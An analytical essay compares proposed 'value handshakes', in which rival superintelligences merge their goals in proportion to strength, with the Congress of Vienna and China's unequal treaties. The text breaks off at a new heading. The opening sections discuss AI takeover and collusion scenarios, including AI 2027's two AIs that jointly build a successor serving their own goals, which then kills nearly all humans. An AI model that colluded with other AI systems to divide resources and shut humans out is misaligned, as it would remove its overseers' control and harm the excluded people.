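# Unequal treaties and victors' settlements as precedents for dividing by power

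## Dividing by power, and the proposal to merge AI objectives that way

States that could have fought over something have often divided it instead, and the stronger side has usually got more. Diplomats have divided territory, trading rights, warships and votes, sometimes between rough equals and sometimes at the expense of a beaten enemy or of people who had no part in the negotiations. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect a similar bargain between future AI systems. Under this proposal, called a value handshake, two rival superintelligences (systems far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task) would replace themselves with one successor that serves both sets of goals, rather than fight or draw a border.

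The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the idea with a thought experiment in his 2018 post "The Hour I First Believed", which LessWrong's entry *Values handshakes* quotes. Humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is thumbtacks. When the two systems meet, both calculate that the paperclip system would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Because they agree on the odds, both rewrite themselves as a child system, designed in advance, that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix.

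The post came out on April Fools' Day, and its opening lines, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) carries, describe it as holiday speculation about the nature of God, so it would be unfair to hold Alexander to every detail. But an earlier version of the idea was serious. In *trade or merge?*, a message sent to a mailing list in July 2008, Dai (2008) described two AIs that build a third to optimize a weighted average of their utility functions, the formulas that score how desirable each outcome is to each AI.

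### Why merging might beat war and partition

Alexander gives several reasons for not fighting. Either side might lose and disappear. Both would spend resources on making weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be so weakened that a third party could destroy it, and a losing superintelligence might do terrible damage as it lost, perhaps destroying the universe. If both sides can already predict who would win and how, they would learn nothing from the war.

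These reasons apply equally to an ordinary peace treaty that gives each side half the universe. Alexander thinks a merger is better because some resources may suit paperclips and others thumbtacks, and a merged system can put each to its best use without any trade. He also thinks it would present a united front to outsiders.

To compare these options, suppose a universe has 100 star systems. Sixty can each yield either 2 units of paperclips or 1 of thumbtacks, and the other 40 can each yield either 1 unit of paperclips or 2 of thumbtacks. Any territory a side receives contains both types of system in the same 60-40 proportion. A war would destroy a tenth of everything.

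| Arrangement | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| War (average result) | 86.4 | 50.4 |
| Half the systems each | 80 | 70 |
| Territory split 60-40 | 96 | 56 |
| Merger | 120 | 80 |

The paperclip system has a 60% chance of winning a universe that could yield 160 units, and the fighting would destroy a tenth of that yield. It can expect 86.4 units on average from a war but only 80 from an equal split, so it would do better to fight. The basic case for proportional shares is that an equal split fails because the stronger party can expect more from a war. A 60-40 split of territory gives each side what it could expect on average from a costless war, and it avoids the destruction of a real one. The merger does better still, because the successor makes only paperclips where they are easy to make and only thumbtacks elsewhere.

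However, two systems that had split the territory 60-40 could also reach 120 and 80 by swapping 24 star systems for 24 others. The merger's advantage over a partition therefore lies in avoiding the difficulty of arranging such swaps. Dai argued this by comparing AIs to companies. Two corporations that trade must haggle and enforce their contracts, and they miss opportunities when one knows something the other does not. Merging avoids some of this but adds agency costs, the permanent expense of making sure that managers and staff serve the owners. Dai thought AIs could avoid agency costs too, because each would have to check only once, during construction, that the new system would optimize the agreed function.

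A merger might also address a problem that treaties handle badly. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) restates the standard point from the theory of conflict that a side gaining strength cannot credibly promise to honor the present bargain later, so the weakening side may attack early. After a merger, neither original party remains to grow stronger and demand better terms.

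AI 2027, a scenario by Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI employee) and others, sketches one way to get to that point safely. The American and Chinese AIs jointly design a successor and install it gradually on both sides' hardware, with each side monitoring the other. If one side defects when the replacement is 30% complete, it must fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new system, as well as all of its opponent's. AI 2027 concedes that nobody can build such a successor today, and that the replacement would still be tricky even if somebody could.

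Human governments might want a shared system for similar reasons. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers two nations choosing whether to own one powerful AI jointly or race each other with separate ones, and warns that they could end up racing if they can't agree on the joint system's policy.

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* raises the more basic doubt that AIs may well lack explicit utility functions, which would leave nothing to average. It compares reading another system's source code to humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. That seems a fair objection to how easily Dai's two AIs check their successor. It leaves open what the weights should be if somebody solves the engineering problem.

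### What "in proportion to strength" means

A power-proportional division gives each party a share that matches its relative strength, usually its chance of winning a fight. Alexander's 60-40 mix is a pure example. In a merged AI, the merger weights play this role by setting how much each party's objective counts. They can differ from shares of output, so a weight of 0.6 need not produce 60% paperclips.

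The definition is less simple than it sounds because strength has more than one meaning. Alexander had used the phrase "values handshake" in an earlier story, Slate Star Codex's *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, and two readers' comments beneath it bear on the 60-40 rule. One reader noted that a system which values every additional paperclip equally would take a 50.001% chance of the whole universe over the certainty of half. This is an objection to equal division between unequal parties, but a much weaker one to proportional division. A system with a 60% chance of winning gains nothing on average by giving up a certain 60% to fight for the whole, and it loses if the war uses up or destroys any resources.

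The other comment is harder to answer. If attack is so easy that the weaker side can ruin almost all of the stronger side's star systems, then both sides can destroy everything of value, and the reader expected something like a 50-50 split regardless of their chances of victory. If the weaker side can destroy only its own territory, the stronger side can probably extort resources from it. So a division based on each side's chance of winning can differ greatly from one based on how much each side can destroy, and only the first gives 60-40.

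Attitudes to risk also matter. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, three AIs divide the universe outside Earth. Two hostile systems, Deep-2 and Agent-4, take 50% and 25%. Elara-3, which works for the United States and its allies, keeps 25%, although its side would probably win an all-out war. It settles for so little because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and prefers a smaller certain share to the risk of losing everything. The scenario is not evidence of how AIs would behave, but in any bargain, the side that fears a fight more has to make concessions to avoid it.

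Even Alexander does not keep weights strictly proportional to power. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a critical commentary on the post, quotes a later passage in which powerful superintelligences might choose weights that would serve them well if they had turned out weak. The commentator doubts this is as easy as it sounds, because it is unclear which imaginary starting position the parties should reason from.

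### Three arrangements that share the name "settlement"

Historians use "settlement" for at least three different arrangements, and a value handshake resembles them to very different degrees.

In a division among the strong, every party could seriously harm the others, and each signs because it prefers its share to the risks of a contest. Two examples are the limits that the main naval powers put on their battle fleets in 1922 and the handshake between the paperclip and thumbtack systems.

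In an imposed settlement, one side dictates the terms, even if the other side signs. Political scientists routinely distinguish imposed settlements from negotiated ones. The project *Does Force or Agreement Lead to Peace?*, for example, collected and coded both types for militarized disputes between states from 1816 to 2001. An unequal treaty is obtained under pressure and gives one side lasting rights over the other without reciprocity, as China's and Japan's treaties with the Western powers did in the nineteenth century.

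Strong states have also divided land that belonged to neither of them. Churchill and Stalin came close to this in October 1944, when they set percentages for their influence in the countries of south-eastern Europe. In that case the excluded parties, meaning the people or states whose fate is decided in a settlement without their consent, were whole nations.

A victors' settlement is the set of terms that the winners of a war impose on the losers or third parties, or agree among themselves. A single settlement may be both a careful bargain among the winners and an order dictated to everyone else. The same is true of AI mergers. In AI 2027, the successor is a compromise between two AIs' own goals, though the American and Chinese governments believe it will serve both countries and the rest of the world. It later kills nearly all humans. The two AIs negotiated as the winners do in such a settlement,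 while humanity was in the position of a third party whose land the winners divide.

Dai worried about a milder form of the same exclusion. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that humans could live comfortably beside far more capable robots if the robots used the same law to keep peace among themselves and with people. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied that AIs able to merge their utility functions would not need law among themselves, so humans could not count on sharing its protection.

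### Why a famous precedent may not be proportional

The collapse of a harsh peace is often poor evidence against dividing by power as the value handshake does, mainly because of timing. Alexander's two systems strike their deal before any war, while the weaker one still has a 40% chance of winning. Most peace treaties come after the war, when the loser's chance has shrunk to almost nothing. Suppose a state entered a war with a 40% chance of winning, lost, and would now have a 5% chance if it resumed fighting. A treaty that leaves it with 10% of what was at stake is generous given its odds at the armistice but very harsh given its odds before the war. If the state later tears up that treaty, we learn little about whether it would have kept to one that gave it 40%.

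The powerful states may also have divided what they took by a rule unrelated to their relative strength. They may have taken equal shares, kept whatever their armies already occupied, or compensated a rival in one place for gains in another. A division made by the powerful is not necessarily proportional to power, but it is easy to confuse with one that is, because the weak do badly under both.

### Five questions for every case

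The cases range from the Congress of Vienna in 1814–1815 to voting power in today's United Nations and International Monetary Fund. Asking the same five questions about each makes them comparable.

1. *How did the parties measure power?* The handshake assumes that both sides know the odds and agree on them. Real negotiators have had to use stand-ins such as tonnage, population, money or the position of armies, and each stand-in favors somebody.

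2. *Whom did the settlement exclude?* The answer may be a defeated state, a small ally or the inhabitants of a province. Excluded parties can matter to the terms' survival as well as to their justice, since they owe the bargain nothing.

3. *Who accepted the terms?* A signature is weak evidence here, because governments sign under threat. What matters more is perceived legitimacy: the belief of those under an arrangement that they ought to comply with it, whether or not the belief is justified. A government may hold this belief while its public does not.

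4. *How could the parties revise the terms?* A revision procedure is an agreed way to change them, such as an expiry date, a periodic review or an amendment rule. Alexander's merger has none, and the two parties who might have asked for one no longer exist.

5. *What ended the terms?* Durability here means how long the main terms stay in force, judged together with how they end: by force, negotiation, expiry or neglect. Statistical researchers usually measure something else. Quackenbush and Venteicher (2008), in *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict*, for instance, study whether a pair of states falls into another militarized dispute. The two measures can come apart. A peace may hold for decades after the parties have negotiated away every clause of the treaty that began it, and a treaty may stay formally in force between states that keep clashing over other things.

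## The Congress of Vienna, 1814–1815

At the Congress of Vienna, the powers that had beaten Napoleon redrew the map of Europe. It looks like a promising precedent for dividing by power, because the negotiators counted what they were sharing out and the great powers then avoided war with one another for almost forty years. According to King's Collections' *The Congress of Vienna*, the Congress met from September 1814 to 9 June 1815, with Prince Metternich, the Austrian foreign minister, in the chair. Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia conducted the main negotiations. Talleyrand, foreign minister of the restored French monarchy, took part on and off as a disruptive fifth party.

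In a secret article of the peace they made with France in May 1814, the four victors reserved for themselves the right to decide what to do with the conquered territories. The smaller states still sent delegates to Vienna, expecting to be heard. The great powers could think of no acceptable way to tell them they would have no part in that decision, so they kept postponing the formal opening and negotiated informally.

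### The rule of compensation

Eighteenth-century diplomats already divided territory by a rule of compensation, under which one power's gain entitled its rivals to equivalent gains. In *Territory and Commitment*, the political scientist Slantchev (2005) connects the rule with a change in how rulers saw land, from a family inheritance to a tradable commodity that supplied soldiers and taxes. A standing army took 40–50% of a state's spending in peacetime and as much as 80–90% in war, so rulers preferred bargaining to fighting, and to bargain they needed something to offer.

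Poland is the standard example of compensation. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the country in successive partitions until no Polish state remained. This let the three rivals expand without fighting each other, by taking land from a neighbor too weak to stop them.

Equal compensation differs from a division proportional to power. Suppose one state has 6 million inhabitants, its rival has 3 million, and each takes 1 million people from a weak neighbor. If population is a fair guide to strength, the first state is twice as strong but gets only half of the spoils. A proportional division would have given it about 1.33 million people and its rival 0.67 million, keeping their populations at two to one. Equal compensation narrows the ratio to seven to four. It stops either side from falling further behind in absolute numbers, but does not depend on who would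 win a war.

Compensation also failed to produce stable borders. Rulers acquired provinces they had no use for, just to trade them later, and a new coalition could undo any distribution of land it wanted to change. The statesmen at Vienna nevertheless kept the practice. As the History News Network explains, they believed that a satisfied country would be less inclined to challenge the settlement.

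### Counting souls

To compensate one another, the powers needed to agree on how much each piece of land was worth. They set up a Statistical Commission to count the inhabitants, or "souls", of the territories at issue. The count mattered especially to Prussia, which had lost much of its land after Napoleon defeated it and now demanded to be restored to its earlier size. Assessing that demand meant working out how many subjects Prussia had once had, how many it had recovered and how many it was still owed. Its delegation included Hoffmann, one of Europe's best statisticians.

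The commission counted inhabitants without regard to their nationality, religion or education. Talleyrand complained that this took no account of the quality of the territories, but the other powers rebuffed him. He had an interest in the matter, since France was a defeated state with no claims of its own and had good reason to question the measure its enemies were using to gain territory. Les Amis de Talleyrand quote him as telling a Dutch envoy, Hans von Gagern, on arriving in Vienna that France asked only for a just distribution of forces among the powers.

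He was still right, as Prussia's own share shows. Prussia gave up Polish lands whose serfs were obedient and received Catholic Rhinelanders who had picked up liberal ideas during twenty years of French rule. A count of souls treats the two groups as equal, though people in 1815 could see the political disadvantage to Prussia. The count also left out the economic potential of the western lands. Contemporaries considered them useless, and nobody foresaw that they would be the basis of Prussian industry fifty years later.

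The commission is also an imperfect example of division by power, because it measured the land on offer and only indirectly the strength of the states that wanted it. Population added to a state's strength, since people paid taxes and served in armies, but the commission could not determine how many people each power was entitled to. Prussia based its claim on what it had owned in the past, and Russia on the land its army occupied.

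### Poland and Saxony

These two ways of making a claim conflicted over Poland and Saxony, and the dispute brought the allies close to war with each other. Tsar Alexander I of Russia wanted most of the Duchy of Warsaw, a Polish state that Napoleon had created largely out of Prussia's share of the partitions. If Russia kept it, Prussia would need compensation elsewhere. Prussia asked for the whole kingdom of Saxony, whose king had been slow to abandon Napoleon. This request alarmed Austria, Prussia's rival for leadership in Germany.

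Alexander's army settled the Polish half of the dispute. Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, protested that the tsar should not base his claim on conquest and defy the general opinion of Europe. Alexander told Talleyrand that he had 200,000 men in the duchy and challenged the other powers to drive them out. By early December 1814, Austria and Britain had given up opposing him over Poland.

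Prussia did not give up on Saxony, and proposed moving the Saxon king to a new kingdom in the west, on the French border. According to Slantchev, the objection was that his new state would be too weak to serve as a barrier against France, and nobody objected that it was wrong to uproot a lawful ruler. Metternich won British support, and on 3 January 1815 Austria and Britain signed a secret treaty with France, their enemy the previous spring, to block Prussia's plans. Three days later the French envoys wrote to Paris that the three delegations were in perfect agreement not to let Berlin and St. Petersburg lay down the law. Their letter appears in *Mémoires du prince de Talleyrand*.

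Alexander now had to decide whether to risk a war for his ally, Prussia. He already had what he wanted in Poland, so he joined the others in pressing Prussia to compromise. On 12 January France sat for the first time with the four victors in a Council of Five, which then made the crucial decisions. The Saxon king lost about half of his kingdom to Prussia, which took the rest of its compensation on the Rhine. He was furious when the powers' representatives told him of the division, and they told him that they had come for his consent and did not want his opinion.

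Slantchev argues that each power came out of these negotiations with benefits roughly matching its military strength. He cites army sizes for 1816, which the historian Paul Kennedy compiled:

| Power | Soldiers in 1816 | Share of the five armies | Main results of the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 800,000 | 52% | Most of the Duchy of Warsaw |
| Britain | 255,000 | 17% | Captured colonies with naval bases; friendly states on the North Sea coast |
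| Austria | 220,000 | 14% | Lombardy and Venetia; gave up Belgium |
| France | 132,000 | 9% | Survived as a great power, without its conquests |
| Prussia | 130,000 | 8% | Half of Saxony, the Rhineland and Posen |

The top of the table fits his argument well. Russia had by far the largest army and won the dispute it cared about most, though its troops were less ready for war than one would expect from their number. Britain's strength was its navy, which the table omits, and most of its gains were overseas. The bottom fits less well, since Prussia had the smallest army and still acquired a great deal. Historians disagree about whether it did well. A. J. P. Taylor called its share a practical joke that the great powers had played on the weakest of their number, while James Sheehan called Prussia the big winner among the German states. This disagreement makes it hard to test the claim that benefits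 matched strength.

The Saxon compromise is also hard to explain by any simple rule of dividing by strength. By the 1816 figures, Russia and Prussia together had 930,000 soldiers, against 607,000 for Austria, Britain and France. The side with more men backed down because Russia would not fight for Saxony as it would have fought for Poland. Each power's strength therefore depended on the issue and on which allies would join it. The negotiators at Vienna had no single pair of odds to agree on, as Scott Alexander's two AIs do.

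### The treatment of France

The allies were mild toward France. In 1814 they took away Napoleon's conquests but, as German History in Documents and Images notes, imposed no territorial losses or reparations on the restored king, Louis XVIII. Napoleon escaped from exile in late February 1815, retook power in March and lost at Waterloo in June. The second peace, signed that November, was harsher. It cut France back to its 1790 borders, charged it an indemnity of 700 million francs and made it support an army of occupation.

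Even so, the occupying army left ahead of schedule, and in 1818, at the Congress of Aix-la-Chapelle, the four victors admitted France to a new alliance of five. Still wary of France, they also renewed their old alliance against it at the same meeting and told the French government so in confidence. They had also surrounded France with stronger neighbors, including an enlarged kingdom of the Netherlands in the north, Prussia on the Rhine and a strengthened Sardinia in the south.

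The allies gave France milder terms than the victors of 1919 gave Germany. The Duke of Wellington argued for leniency on practical grounds. If the allies took too much land from France, he reasoned, the French would wait for a good opportunity to take it back, and the allies' gains would be of little use against a national effort to recover them.

Rivalry among the winners helped France at least as much as Wellington's reasoning did. After Waterloo, Prussia tried to detach Alsace-Lorraine and Russia tried to dictate to the government in Paris. On Slantchev's account, Castlereagh joined Metternich in stopping them only when an understanding between Russia and France began to look possible. Austria and Britain needed a France strong enough to help them restrain Russia. France had almost no chance of winning a renewed war in late 1815, so a division based on those odds would have left it with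 very little. The treatment of France, the most admired part of the settlement, therefore departed from division in proportion to power.

### Why the great powers kept the peace

Great powers fought each other much less often after the Congress than in the century before it. Slantchev takes his figures from the political scientist Kalevi Holsti, who counted 34 European conflicts between 1715 and 1814. Great powers fought each other 20 times in that period, and 23 of the conflicts concerned territory. In the roughly fifty years after the Congress, Holsti counted 13 wars involving European states. Only one of these, the Crimean War of 1853–1856, was between great powers.

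The oldest explanation is the balance of power, in which states combine against any one of them that threatens to dominate. Schroeder argued in *Did the Vienna Settlement Rest on a Balance of Power?* (1992) that this misreads the period, because Britain at sea and Russia on land were far stronger than the other three great powers, and nobody could have stopped them if they had acted together. In a reply the same year, Gruner (1992) defended a version of the older view, describing a reformed balance with built-in checks that the statesmen had designed for states of different sizes. The two disagree partly about what "balance" means, since Schroeder was arguing against a system of roughly equal powers and Gruner's version does not require equality.

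Henry Kissinger, later US secretary of state, emphasized legitimacy in a 1956 article on the Congress. He meant that every major power accepted the general framework and agreed on which aims and methods were permissible, so none was dissatisfied enough to try to overturn the settlement. It did not have to be just. This is perceived legitimacy only among the great powers, and even among them France is a doubtful case. French statesmen routinely denounced the system of 1815, but once in office, as Schroeder himself observed, they usually realized that France had more to lose than to gain by destroying it. That sounds more like prudence than a belief that they ought to comply.

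Schroeder's own explanation is mutual restraint. He thought the statesmen had learned from a generation of war and now shared norms their predecessors had lacked, including respect for one another's rights, security and status. According to the Security History Network (2019), he also held that the powers widely accepted that they should manage Europe's crises together. Russia's conduct is the best evidence for this. By 1822 Britain had withdrawn from active involvement in continental affairs, and Russia could have bullied a badly weakened Austria but did not.

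Slantchev accepts that Russia held back, but thinks it did so because it was satisfied with winning Poland and had little reason to put the system at risk. In his view, the rulers of 1815 wanted the same things as their predecessors, but the new borders gave the strongest powers enough to be content and ensured that any other state that tried to change them would face a coalition able to stop it. He complains that Schroeder describes a change of attitude without explaining where it came from, and points out that the same governments readily went back to war once the system had broken down.

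Slantchev also states what would count against his own theory, such as a British or Russian attempt to revise the borders, or a French or Prussian attempt that nobody opposed. But a satisfied Russia and a restrained Russia would behave in much the same way as long as the terms suited it. The Polish dispute supports Slantchev, because Russia showed no restraint until it had what it wanted. His objection that Schroeder doesn't explain the change of heart is weaker, because more than twenty years of war could plausibly change what statesmen were willing to risk, even if the lesson later wore off.

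### The people who had no say

All of these theories explain peace among the great powers, but not wider acceptance of the settlement. The powers excluded many parties. They restored only 38 of the more than 350 German states that had existed before Napoleon, though he had abolished most of the others. They returned much of Italy to Austrian control and placed the Belgians under the Dutch king. Most of the Duchy of Warsaw became a kingdom under the tsar, which *Russian Poland* describes as a semi-autonomous Polish state.

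In 1830 the Belgians and the Poles both revolted. Britain and France backed Belgian independence, which greatly displeased Austria and Prussia. The other powers could tolerate the change because Belgium became neutral and did not join France. The Polish rising began on 29 November, and Russia crushed it the following year. No great power went to war for the Poles, whose country lay well inside Russia's sphere of influence.

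These cases also show how the settlement could be revised in practice. In 1846 the British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, said that nobody could change the borders set by the Vienna treaty without the consent of the other powers that were party to it. A people who wanted a change therefore needed great powers to sponsor it, and the Poles had no such sponsor, while the Belgians found two.

The territorial terms outlasted the union of Belgium and Holland, but they eventually ended by force. The Crimean War turned Russia from a defender of the system into a power with little interest in upholding it. Between 1859 and 1871, wars in Italy and Germany eliminated most of the small and medium-sized states that had separated the great powers. Prussia, the weakest of the five great powers in 1816, led the unification of Germany. Its economy drew heavily on the Rhineland, which it had accepted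 in place of the rest of Saxony.

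## China's unequal treaties, 1842–1943

Unlike the statesmen at Vienna, who mostly wanted land, the foreign powers that forced treaties on China after 1842 mostly wanted trade. They left the Qing dynasty in charge of the country but took specific powers away from it. The last of the main privileges ended in 1943, about thirty years after the dynasty fell, so they lasted much longer than one might expect of terms signed under threat.

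### How the treaty system worked

Craven (2005), in *What Happened to Unequal Treaties?*, observes that the agreements Western powers made with China, Japan and Siam (now Thailand) were remarkably similar. Each opened named seaports to foreign trade, fixed import duties and gave foreigners immunity from local courts. They had no time limit, and few provided for revision.

The immunity from local courts is called extraterritoriality. A foreigner in China answered to his own country's consul, under that country's law. A Chinese shopkeeper who wanted to sue an American customer had to go to the American consul. A Chinese merchant in the United States had no immunity from American courts.

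Western governments justified this by pointing to torture in Chinese criminal justice, corruption among officials, and the punishment of whole groups for one member's offense. More mildly, they said the two legal systems were simply different. Craven replies that respect for difference cannot explain why the immunity was not reciprocal, or why foreign consuls at Shanghai's "mixed court" eventually judged disputes that involved no foreigners.

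The consular courts also worked badly. An international commission reported in 1926 that consular judges lacked training and that many appeals had to go to the foreigner's home country. A defendant could not bring a counterclaim against someone of another nationality. Foreigners generally escaped Chinese traffic, tax and press laws, and Chinese people wanted by the courts took refuge on foreign premises.

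The treaties also limited China to a 5% tariff on imports, so the country could not protect new industries or raise duties when it needed money. It often collected less than 5% because many duties were fixed sums that lagged behind prices. The powers agreed in 1901 to raise the duties to an effective 5%, and had to agree to do so again in 1917.

Foreigners also governed parts of some Chinese cities. In 1845 the British consul and the local authorities agreed on a self-governing foreign settlement in Shanghai, and by 1914 eight nations had such settlements in thirteen cities.

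### From Nanjing to the Boxer Protocol

Britain obtained the first of these treaties at Nanjing in 1842, at the end of the First Opium War. China opened Shanghai and four other ports, abolished the merchant monopoly through which foreigners had been forced to trade, paid an indemnity and ceded Hong Kong Island. Over the next two years, agreements with Britain, the United States and France added extraterritoriality and most-favored-nation clauses, the latter entitling each state to any privilege that China later granted to another.

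A second war, against Britain and France, led to the treaties of Tianjin in 1858. China opened more ports, allowed foreigners to travel inland, promised to protect Christian missionaries and accepted permanent foreign diplomats in the capital. The Qing court regarded foreign envoys as bearers of tribute to the emperor, so Britain's treaty exempted its ambassador from any ritual that would treat the British sovereign as inferior to China's. Craven points out the contradiction that Britain, backed by warships, demanded diplomatic equality in a treaty whose other terms were far from equal.

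The court resisted ratifying the treaties, and the war resumed. British and French troops were occupying Beijing when the Qing signed the Conventions of Beijing in 1860. These confirmed the Tianjin terms and gave Britain part of Kowloon, across the harbor from Hong Kong Island.

In 1895 China lost a war to Japan, which it had long regarded as a tributary. Under the Treaty of Shimonoseki, China ceded Taiwan and the Penghu islands, gave up its overlordship of Korea and paid an indemnity. Japanese firms gained the right to open factories in the treaty ports. China borrowed abroad to pay the indemnity. *Modern China's financial obligations and strategies, 1901–1925* (Chang and Kao, 2023) puts the principal and interest of China's foreign debts at 672.2 million taels. A tael was a little more than an ounce of silver.

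In 1900 the Boxers, an anti-foreign movement, attacked foreigners and Chinese Christians, and an international force occupied Beijing. In September 1901 China accepted peace terms with eleven foreign powers, recorded in UCLA's *Boxer Protocol (Peking)* (1901). The terms gave foreign governments exclusive control of the district around their legations, barred Chinese people from living there, and allowed foreign troops to occupy twelve places between the capital and the sea. China agreed to demolish its forts at Dagu, stop importing arms for two years, and suspend official examinations for five years in cities where foreigners had been massacred or mistreated. An imperial edict made membership in an anti-foreign society punishable by death.

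The Protocol also illustrates how little a signature proves. The emperor had accepted the powers' conditions "in their entirety" the previous December, while their troops were in his capital. In the final text, the powers agreed to withdraw most of these troops as a concession to "the wish of China".

### Equal rights for unequal powers

China signed these terms because it was weak, but the most-favored-nation clause suggests that the powers mostly did not divide the benefits among themselves by strength. When Japan won the right to open factories in 1895, British and German firms could open them too. Small states with treaties, such as Belgium, received the same commercial rights as Britain. If the powers had weighted one another's interests by military strength, as in a value handshake, Belgium's interests would have counted for almost nothing.

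Equal rights did not produce equal profits, because a country with many merchants and ships gained more from an open port than one with few. But the gains were roughly proportional to trade, and a state could trade a great deal even if it was militarily weaker than its rivals.

The clause also gave states that had stayed out of a war the same rights as those that had won it. Britain seems to have accepted this willingly. Its government told Lord Elgin, who negotiated at Tianjin, that it wanted no exclusive advantages for British trade and hoped to share whatever it obtained with all other nations. Britain expected to win most of the trade anyway, so it had little to lose by sharing.

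Sharing of this kind works only for rights that several states can hold at once, such as trading at Shanghai, and not for a private naval base such as Port Arthur. When the powers began to demand territory in the late 1890s, they went back to something like the compensation their predecessors had practiced in Poland. *Unequal Treaties* (Lam, 2023) sets out the sequence. Germany took a 99-year lease on Jiaozhou Bay, and Russia took Port Arthur for 25 years. Britain responded by leasing Weihaiwei for as long as Russia stayed at Port Arthur. France obtained Guangzhouwan for 99 years, and Britain added the New Territories, next to Hong Kong, for the same period. Strength still determined who could join in. When Italy demanded Sanmen Bay in 1899, the Qing refused, and Italy did not get it.

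The Boxer indemnity looks more like a division by weights, because the powers gave each claimant a percentage. China owed 450 million taels, payable over 39 years at 4% interest, which brought the total to about 982 million taels.

| Recipient | Share of the indemnity | Principal, in millions of taels |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 28.97% | 130.4 |
| Germany | 20.02% | 90.1 |
| France | 15.75% | 70.9 |
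| Britain | 11.25% | 50.6 |
| Japan | 7.73% | 34.8 |
| United States | 7.32% | 32.9 |
| Italy, Belgium, Austria-Hungary and smaller claimants | 8.96% | 40.3 |

The percentages came from claims for loss and expense. According to the Protocol, the total combined the indemnities due to states, companies, societies, private individuals and some Chinese. The states included the cost of the armies they had sent, so a power received more if it sent a large expedition or estimated its costs generously. This favored the strong to some extent, since only a strong state could send a large army so far. But Russia's share was more than two and a half times that of Britain, which had the world's largest navy, and that ratio is hard to read as an estimate of which of them would win a war.

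### National humiliation and Qing agency

Many Chinese accounts treat the Treaty of Nanjing as the start of a "century of humiliation". *China in the age of unequal treaties* (2024) summarizes this story as one of inevitable decline from 1842, with China accepting more than five hundred unequal treaties by the early 1900s. Nobody has a definitive count, and Lam cites one range of 500 to 1,356 and another estimate of 745, which suggests that people define unequal treaties differently.

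Some historians now object that this account treats the Qing as passive losers. One of their arguments draws on the wording of the Nanjing treaty, whose Chinese and English texts were equally authoritative. Lam (2024), in *The Gentle Civilizer of the Far East*, compares the two texts and finds different interpretations of the war and its consequences. Lam argues that the Qing drew on their experience of managing the Inner Asian frontier and tried to let Chinese and European ideas of world order coexist. The court could regard its concessions as a superior ruler's favors to barbarians. Lam therefore dates the turning point to 1860, when foreign troops were in Beijing and the Qing had to accept a subordinate position.

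The treaty of 1842 could seem legitimate to both governments even though they believed different things about it, but this also made the arrangement fragile. As educated Chinese adopted the Western idea of sovereignty and came to understand the treaties as the foreigners did, the emperor's supposed favors began to look like the sale of national rights, and the treaties became less acceptable to them.

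*China in the age of unequal treaties* examines the suggestion that the treaties may also have helped the Qing deter aggression and keep some of their sovereignty. This is plausible because states with equal access to the whole of China had something to lose if one of them annexed a large part of it. In 1915, for example, the United States told Japan and China that it would recognize no agreement between them that damaged American treaty rights or China's territorial integrity. But equal access did not prevent the leases of 1898 or the loss of Taiwan, so any such protection was limited.

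Chang and Kao make a similar case about the Boxer debt. China paid in silver until 1905, but silver had fallen below the exchange rates fixed in the Protocol, so the creditors were losing money. Led by the United States, they demanded another 8 million taels, divided according to what each was still owed. Chang and Kao think China had legal grounds to refuse, since an annex to the Protocol listed the yearly payments in taels. Prince Qing, who handled the matter for the court, gave in at once and borrowed the money from a British bank.

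Critics at the time called such conduct treason. Chang and Kao call it a "diplomacy of appeasement" and argue that it kept relations with the Western powers peaceful for almost 25 years and earned China favors. The main favor came in 1917, when the Allies let China postpone its payments for five years and treat the German and Austro-Hungarian shares, about a fifth of the total, as cancelled. But China had just entered the First World War on the Allied side, which explains the concession at least as well as its record as a debtor does.

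The historians who stress agency are right that Qing officials had choices and sometimes used them well. The terms were no less coercive for that, since a government can be resourceful within limits it would never have freely accepted. Their argument also applies far more to the court than to excluded parties such as the people of Taiwan, whose island the court ceded to Japan.

### Seventeen years of asking for revision

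The treaties had no general revision procedure, so the powers improvised a condition. In commercial treaties of 1902 and 1903, Britain, the United States and Japan promised to give up extraterritoriality once China had reformed its laws. Japan had ended extraterritoriality on its own soil in the 1890s by reforming and renegotiating, which gave the Chinese some reason for hope. But the states that held the privilege would decide when China had met the condition.

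The republic that replaced the Qing in 1912 promised to honor the existing treaties and hoped to revise them through diplomacy. At the Paris Peace Conference in 1919, its delegates asked the victors to abolish consular jurisdiction, but the victors refused. At the Washington Conference of 1921–1922, eight powers resolved to give up consular jurisdiction as soon as Chinese law justified it. They also set up the commission that later listed the faults of the consular courts but in 1926 declined to recommend immediate abolition.

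The most-favored-nation clause made matters worse by giving the most stubborn power something close to a veto over taking privileges away. The clause entitled each power to the best terms that any other enjoyed, so a new privilege for one spread to all. Suppose Britain had agreed that China could charge 12% on imports while Japan's treaty still set the limit at 5%. British merchants would have gone on paying 5% until Japan agreed too.

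France used such a position to collect money. The paper franc had lost much of its value by 1922, when China's postponed indemnity payments came due again. China expected to pay France, Belgium, Italy and Spain in paper francs, but the four wanted gold. According to Chang and Kao, France decided not to ratify the customs treaty signed at Washington until China agreed, though the treaty had little to do with the indemnity.

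Some countries lost or gave up their privileges earlier. Germany, Austria and Hungary lost theirs through defeat in the First World War, and in 1921 Germany became the first European great power to sign a formally equal treaty with the republic. The new Soviet government renounced the tsar's privileges in 1919 and put most of this into a treaty in 1924, although it kept its railway in Manchuria. Its example impressed the Kuomintang, the nationalist party that then controlled Guangzhou. The party adopted what it called "revolutionary diplomacy", which meant strikes, boycotts and popular pressure instead of patient negotiation. It supported a general strike and blockade against Hong Kong in 1925–1926. After the Kuomintang seized the British concession at Hankou, Britain surrendered several others, along with Weihaiwei, between 1927 and 1931.

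### The Belgian case

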